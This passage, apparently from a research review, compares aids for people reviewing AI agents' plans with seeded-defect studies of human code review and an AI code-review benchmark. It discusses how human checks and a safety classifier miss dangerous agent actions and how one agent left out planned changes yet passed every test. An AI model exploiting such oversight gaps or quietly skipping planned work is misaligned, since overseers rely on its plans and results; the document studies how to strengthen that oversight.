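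Waypoint also lists what the agent inspected and what it could not access, and collapses the details that only the agent needs. The practitioner whose plan overlooked a rule in another team's wiki might have learned from such a list that the agent had never seen the wiki. Readers can comment on any passage, edit it, add a test or reject an assumption. Anything they leave alone counts as accepted, because the researchers worried that requiring people to confirm every item would encourage them to click through without reading.

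Sixteen people with software experience then planned two new features for Karakeep, a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. One feature let users restore deleted bookmarks from a bin, and the other let them arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand. Each person used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other.

Review and revision, including the agent's time spent on revisions, took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with plan mode (p = 0.001). The researchers also split what participants asked for into individual requests and sorted them by purpose.

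| Purpose of the request | Waypoint | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Add tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correct or add software behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Constrain how the agent builds it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarify something | 17 | 11 |
| Add detail | 8 | 3 |
| Change the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approve part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

People clearly engaged more with the content of the plan when they used Waypoint. We don't know whether they caught more flaws, because Felder and colleagues did not plant any. The agents wrote the plans during the sessions, so participants reviewed different plans, and the researchers had no list of errors they could use to measure catches or false alarms. Some of the 15 requests about behaviour may have corrected mistakes, while others asked for something new, such as a 30-day limit on how long deleted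 bookmarks stay in the bin.

The extra time may explain much of the increase. Requests about behaviour or tests came roughly every eight minutes with Waypoint and every ten with plan mode. The plans also differed, because Waypoint instructs the agent to reread its draft and write down any unstated assumptions.

Testing the finished software doesn't help answer the question either. The researchers had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans and added 16 runs without a plan, and all 48 versions passed every test of the required features. Because even the versions without a plan passed, the results can't be used to tell good reviews from poor ones. Some real problems also went undetected, since one version from plan mode passed even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

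Confidence rose here too. Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes (3.9 against 3.4 out of 5), and 15 of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. Yet they did not score reliably better on a quiz about the plan and the code. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed a real gain in understanding.

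Waypoint may help more after the review than during it. The agents followed 31 of 33 participant requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with plan mode, counting only requests that the researchers could trace into the finished code. Catching a flaw does little good if the agent ignores the correction. The researchers tested Waypoint's display together with its instructions for carrying out the plan, so this benefit may come more from the instructions.

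### Marking the doubtful passages

Readers using Waypoint have to decide for themselves which assumptions are wrong. An older experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested a more direct aid that marked the passages most likely to contain errors. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the method and results, and *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports 140 participants.

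The participants, all research professionals at Accenture, had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts used to generate it, and could use as much of the text as they liked. Purple highlights marked terms that matched the prompt and known sources, and orange highlights marked statements that might be false. A blue list below the text showed what the prompt had included but the output had left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a third saw none.

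People without highlights detected 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for people with orange and blue highlights and 48% for people with all three colours. People without highlights also missed 31% more errors than the others in the first task and 10% more in the second. These are probably relative differences. For example, if people with highlights missed 40% of the errors, 31% more would be about 52%.

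The purple highlights seem to have slowed people down for no benefit. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer than the group without highlights on the first task and 61% longer on the second. With only orange and blue, the increase in time was not statistically significant.

People caught 54% of the omissions with the blue list, up sharply from 17%, but the list showed them what was missing, and they still missed nearly half. The forcing questions that Ghosh and colleagues tested revealed much less, though some of the answer options gave hints. A list like the blue one beside the shared-drive plan, like a checklist of the user's requirements, could reveal the dropped Contracts exclusion but not the missing check.

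The tool was also hypothetical. The researchers made the highlights with a mix of software and human work, whereas a real tool would sometimes mark true statements and miss false ones. They deliberately left some errors unmarked, which could have shown whether highlights draw attention away from the rest of the text, but the article does not report results for these errors separately. It also does not report how often people removed correct statements.

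The three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Gosline, one of the researchers, sees this as a sign of overconfidence (quoted in Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). Alternatively, the highlights may have led people to particular errors without teaching them how to find others. If so, people who grew used to the tool might do no better than before on a text without highlights.

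### Choosing when to ask

An agent can also divide the review into smaller pieces by pausing during the task. *When Should Users Check?* treats the timing of these pauses as a way to save time. Each pause takes the user a few seconds, but without pauses, one early mistake can ruin all the work after it. The user must then search the whole record, correct the first wrong step and wait while the agent redoes the rest.

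If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that an agent gets n steps right in a row is

pⁿ

In the study's shopping task, the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of the 8 steps right, so it would finish without a mistake only about 34% of the time. The researchers' program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of pauses for checking with the shortest expected total time. For a 16-step task, that schedule has a pause after nearly every step if the agent's chance of getting each step right is 70% or lower, but only a single check at the end if the chance is 99%. A schedule designed only to save time will therefore include fewer checks by people as agents become more reliable.

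The researchers tested the schedule by having 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person completed six trials in which the agent made an error at a set point, and one without an error. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled pauses, about 14% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The pauses cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the pauses.

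Although the researchers knew where every error was, they reported neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The schedule is based on the assumption that people always judge correctly when they check, but in the preliminary study with real agents, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials.

Extra pauses might improve detection by giving people several chances to catch an error. Someone who misses half of the errors at each check would miss an early error one time in eight if three checks followed it. This assumes that the checks are independent, which is doubtful because people may pay less attention after approving several steps and may not recheck work they have already accepted.

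The schedule is also based only on time. In the shared-drive task, the most important moment to check is just before step 5 deletes the originals, no matter how reliable the agent is. The researchers suggest that future systems could add required checks before high-stakes actions like this one.

### Better detection or only more confidence?

| Technique | Detection | False alarms | Time | Confidence or preference |
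|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions added to a record (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 54% with or without them | 2 of 24, down to 0 of 24 | About 5% less | Higher, especially in wrong answers people accepted |
| Interactive mathematics solutions (Zhou and colleagues) | 74% with plain text, 81–86% with new formats | Hardly tested | 7–11% less | People preferred the graph |
| Waypoint (Felder and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | More than doubled | More willing to let the agent proceed |
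| Highlighted errors and omissions (MIT and Accenture) | Omissions: 17% without, 48–54% with highlights | Not reported | 43–61% more with three colours, no clear change with two | No change in reported awareness of errors |
| Scheduled pauses (*When Should Users Check?*) | Not reported | Not reported | About 14% less | 81% preferred them |

Only the mathematics formats and the highlights clearly improved detection, and neither experiment used an agent's plan. Time and confidence are easier to measure than detection because nobody has to know where the errors are. But a company that chose a display by those two measures would have picked the redesigned record, even though people caught just as many errors without it.

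## What do seeded-defect studies of human code review add?

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program and comments on it before the change goes in. Inspection is older and more formal. Several people read a program or document separately, note the faults they find, and then usually meet to combine their lists. Researchers have run experiments on both since the 1970s, scoring reviewers against faults the researchers already knew about.

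### Can reading replace testing?

A user can't test a plan by running it, so they have to rely on reading it. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, measured how well reading a program works compared with running it. The participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professional satellite software developers. Each person checked three small programs, using a different technique for each. The study used four programs with 34 faults in all. At least 19 were the original programmers' own mistakes, and the researchers planted some of the rest.

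Code readers worked out what each small part of the program did, combined their findings into a description of the whole, and compared that description with the specification. Functional testers designed tests from the specification and ran them without seeing the code. Structural testers designed tests from the code so that every statement would run, and got the specification only when they checked the results.

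The professionals found a larger share of a program's faults by reading than by testing, a difference of 16 percentage points. Among the students, reading did at least as well as either kind of testing. *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (Basili, 1997) adds that the readers correctly thought they had found about half of the faults, whereas the functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them.

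A reader can therefore do well without running anything, but Basili and Selby's readers had an exact specification and a method for comparing the program with it. A plan is written in prose, so a step can mean several things, and the user's request is rarely a complete specification. But the person reading the plan is often the one who wanted the task done, and they may remember a restriction they forgot to mention, which Basili and Selby's readers could not do.

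Code readers and functional testers both found more omissions than structural testers did, and 44% of the structural testers found none. The structural testers based their tests on the code, so they had no reason to test for something it left out. A user who checks only whether each step of a plan looks sensible likewise has no reason to look for a missing step.

Basili's research group at NASA then made reading part of its normal work, but the number of defects hardly fell. The group suspected that developers were reading less carefully because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. In another experiment, developers who could not test their programs read them more effectively than those who knew they could test later, though Basili gives no figures. Some of the developers Felder and colleagues interviewed also relied on later checks when they accepted plans. If people generally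 do this with plans, they may read most carefully when they know a step can't be undone.

### Inspecting a requirements document

A requirements document, written before a system is built, describes what the system must do. Of the material in these experiments, it is the closest to an agent's plan, because nobody can run it and it can leave out something important. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested three ways of inspecting such documents with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in a second paper with the same title.

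The researchers listed the faults already in the two documents and those they accidentally introduced while adapting them, rather than planting any. A 24-page specification for monitoring the water level in a steam generator had 42 known faults, and a 31-page specification for a car's cruise control had 26. The lists omit any faults the researchers overlooked, so the true detection rates may be lower than the reported ones.

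Participants worked in teams of three. Each member read the document alone for up to two hours, then the team met for up to two hours to agree on a list of faults. Each team used one of three methods.

- **Ad hoc**: readers got a general description of the kinds of fault to look for, including omissions and wrong statements.
- **Checklist**: readers also got a list of questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
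- **Scenarios**: each reader got a detailed procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

The table shows the average share of known faults on the teams' final lists, calculated from the published results for each team.

| Method | Student teams | Professional teams |
|---|---|---|
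| Ad hoc | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenarios | 51% | 38% |

Even with the best method, teams of three professionals, each with up to two hours to read, missed most of the known faults. There were only six professional teams, so each figure in the last column averages four inspections, but the methods ranked in the same order for both groups. The results don't separate omissions from wrong statements, so they can't show which are harder to spot.

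The checklist was no better than ad hoc reading for the students and was worse for the professionals, though other inspection studies have reported benefits from checklists. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are often too general and give the reader no method for finding the answer. A checklist for the shared-drive plan might include the question "Does the plan respect the user's restrictions?" A procedure would have the reader find the step that enforces each restriction in the request.

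The scenarios both gave readers a procedure and divided the work among them, but a single user reading a plan could benefit only from the procedure. The comparison is also weaker because teams that used scenarios for the first document had to use them again for the second. The researchers required this so that people wouldn't carry the procedures over to another method, but they can't rule out that these teams were simply more capable.

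Readers who follow a narrow procedure can still notice faults outside it. The scenarios covered less than half of the known faults, but the student teams that used them found 51% on average, so some teams must have noticed faults the scenarios did not cover.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to plans. Most of each specification was in a formal notation, and few users would spend two hours reviewing a plan. A procedure for reading plans would probably have to take only a minute or two, and no one has tested whether one that short would help.

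### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers sometimes miss a flaw they know enough to recognise because they are looking for something else. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether a warning would help. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each person's code contained one of two planted security flaws, but the instructions did not mention security.

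For 80 people, the code put whatever a user typed straight into a database command, so an attacker could type part of a command and the database would run it. This weakness, called SQL injection, appears in many textbooks. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking that it was in a sensible range, so users could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number.

After the review, the researchers revealed that the study was about security and warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was. People who had not found it could then look again.

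| Planted flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection, but only about one in seven of those who had missed the unchecked number. This suggests that many who missed the injection knew about this kind of flaw but had not been thinking about security.

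No group looked again without a warning, so some of the improvement may come from having a second chance. But the code also contained an ordinary programming error, and none of the 70 people who had missed it reported it when given a second chance. Some of them may not have looked again, but the result suggests that the warning made more difference than the extra time. All the code contained a vulnerability, so the experiment can't show whether the warning also led to false alarms.

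In eight explanations, people who never found the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary error for the vulnerability. Similarly, someone warned about a problem in a plan with several flaws may find a different flaw and think it is the one the warning was about.

Developers also seem to overestimate how often they think about security. In a survey by Braz and Bacchelli (2022), only nine respondents mentioned security when asked what they focus on during code review, but 111 said they always consider it once the researchers brought it up. Even reviewers whose task is to find security flaws may miss many of them. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) tested security review on web applications with SQL injection flaws in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, and Braz and colleagues describe the detection rate as relatively low.

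Pointing reviewers towards one problem doesn't necessarily distract them from others. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which seeing a comment about one bug reminded reviewers to look for bugs they would not usually check for, and did not make them overlook other kinds. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises a less encouraging controlled study of expert developers, in which comments written by an AI model drew their attention to more minor issues but did not help them find more serious ones.

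A user reading a plan is probably thinking mainly about whether it will work. A notice such as "this plan permanently deletes files" might prompt them to consider what could go wrong, as the warning in the experiment did for SQL injection. But that warning was always true. If an agent showed a similar notice with every plan, most of the notices would not point to a real problem, and people might start ignoring them. The notice would also do little to help users who don't know that backup copies can fail.

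### Does the position of a flaw matter?

Fregnan and colleagues tested whether reviewers are more likely to miss a defect near the end of a change. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five files without telling them that two contained planted defects. One defect was in the first file and the other in the last, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half the participants.

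The first defect was in the code for discounts. The documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The second was in the code for shipping costs, where a missing "break" instruction caused the program to apply the UK rate and then double it. The last row of the table combines the two defects.

| Defect | In the first file | In the last file |
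|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both defects | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

Position made a statistically significant difference for the discount error (p = 0.011) but not for the missing instruction (p = 0.35). Both effects were in the same direction, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance, so these results don't show that position matters for only one of the errors.

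Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower when its file came last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) restates this as a finding that bugs in the first file are 64% more likely to be detected, but the original figure is a difference in odds and applies to only one of the two defects.

People had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most said that position had not affected whether they found the defects. The researchers excluded people who spent less than ten minutes and left no comments, so the effect could be larger among hurried reviewers.

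The five files had between 220 and 315 lines in total, while the saved coding plans that Abubakar and colleagues collected averaged 178 lines. A similar effect is therefore plausible in long plans, but less so in a six-step plan that fits on one screen. The effect would matter because the riskiest steps often come late. In the shared-drive plan, for example, the agent has to list and copy the files before it can delete them.

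The order of steps in a plan also matters, while the order of files in a code review usually doesn't. Code review tools generally list files alphabetically, so they could show the riskiest file first without changing the program. An agent can't move the deletion to the top of its plan without making the plan wrong or confusing, but it could put a short summary above the plan that names the deletion and links to it.

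### Does the size of a change matter?

Many software teams encourage developers to keep changes small, but none of the experiments in this section tested that advice by planting the same defect in a small change and a large one. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reviewed larger changes less effectively and left fewer useful comments. Some of this evidence comes from records of everyday reviews, in which the larger changes may also have been more complicated or more urgent. Limiting the size of changes may be sensible, but any particular line limit is a rule of thumb rather than an experimental finding.

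Porter, Siy and Votta noted in *A Review of Software Inspections* (1995) that everyone agreed inspections were effective, but that it was unclear whether they were worth their cost.

A controlled experiment on memory suggests one reason size could matter. According to Fregnan and colleagues, Baum and others found that reviewers with greater working memory, the ability to hold information in mind during a task, were better at finding defects that involved several separate parts of the code. The relationship was weak for other defects.

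The unsafe step in the shared-drive plan is this kind of flaw, because a reader has to remember step 3 to see the danger in step 5. If 20 steps separated them, more readers would probably miss the connection.

Splitting the plan into smaller pieces could make this worse, because the reader might approve the copying in one request and the deletion in another. It would also add approval requests, and Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after they had answered many prompts. So the advice to make code changes smaller may not apply to plans.

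### Do expertise and a second reader help?

In Basili and Selby's study, years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults found across all participants. The most experienced professionals, who averaged 15 years in the field, found more faults than their colleagues, but the intermediate and junior groups did not reliably differ. People who spent longer looking for faults did not find more of them.

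Recent practice at reviewing code had mixed effects. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, people who often reviewed code were more likely to find the security flaw. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, frequent reviewers were less likely to find the missing "break", and no measure of experience reliably predicted who would find the discount error.

In Porter and Votta's comparison, the students did better than the professionals with all three methods. The students were taking a course in formal methods, and much of each document was in a formal notation, so they may have understood it better. Specific knowledge may also matter more than general experience when people read plans. The owner of the shared drive may know which files matter but not that backup copies can fail, while an experienced administrator from another company may know about backup failures but not which files matter.

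Basili describes a NASA project that supports having a second reader who knows different things. Two developers read all the code and could not test it themselves. Only 26% of the faults were found by both. If that is a percentage of the faults that at least one reader found, and each found the same number, then either reader alone would have found 63% of them.

The two-team method described by Pfleeger estimates how many faults the two readers missed. By that estimate, each reader caught about 41% of all the faults, and together they caught about two-thirds, or less if both tended to miss the same ones.

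Discussing the document added little in Porter and Votta's experiment. On average, professional teams first noticed 5.0% of the faults at the meeting, but left out 6.7% that a member had already found. For student teams, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Members may have forgotten some of the omitted faults or let their teammates talk them out of reporting them.

Most plans have only one human reader. An agent could also send risky plans to a colleague, and these results suggest that the two people should read separately and that either one's objection should count. An AI model could also be the second reader, but the benefit depends on how much the errors it catches overlap with those the person catches. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked only six dangerous commands that the classifier had let through.

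### Looking in the right place is not enough

A reviewer can read a faulty passage and still not see what is wrong with it. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, people had the last file on screen for about six minutes on average, yet 60% of them missed the defect in it. Having a file on screen doesn't prove that someone read it, though. It is easier to tell whether an AI reviewer read a file because researchers can check a log of every file the AI opened.

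Yang and colleagues built a benchmark for AI code reviewers from 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a real bug that developers later confirmed and fixed, so the researchers did not need to plant any. They gave the AI reviewers each change, its description and a copy of the whole project, but did not tell them that there was a bug.

| What the AI reviewer did | Share of runs |
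|---|---|
| Inspected the file with the defect | 95.6% |
| Commented on that file | 80.2% |
| Identified the bug | 56.2% |

If the runs in each row are a subset of those in the row above, 43.8% of runs missed the bug, but only a tenth of these failures happened because the reviewer never opened the right file. In about a third, it opened the file but didn't comment on it, and in the remaining majority, it commented on something else in the file. Some of those comments may have been correct, since the benchmark checks only for the known bug.

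Some AI reviewers trusted what the author had written about the code. In one task, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted the code. In another task, the best-performing model treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and used it to judge the rest of the file.

A reassuring heading above a faulty step could mislead a person reading a plan, much like the green ticks in the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

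The AI reviewers also did worse on larger changes and better on bugs they could see in the change itself, without consulting the rest of the project. The odds of detecting these visible bugs were about 2.6 times the odds for other bugs. These results come from comparing different changes, so they don't show whether the same bug would be harder to detect in a larger change.

None of this measures how well people review code. AI reviewers opened nearly every relevant file, while people may stop reading before they reach the flaw, so a much larger share of human misses could come from not looking at the relevant code. Yang and colleagues chose half of their benchmark's tasks from bugs that human reviewers had caught and half from bugs that came to light after the change was merged, which is why they write that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs.

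The AI results are also changing quickly. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from about five months earlier. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because every change contains a bug and the score doesn't count incorrect comments.

Experiments on plans should record where people looked as well as whether they named the flaw. People who never reached the faulty step might benefit from a shorter plan or a summary of the risky steps, while those who read the step without seeing the problem would need more information about what it does.
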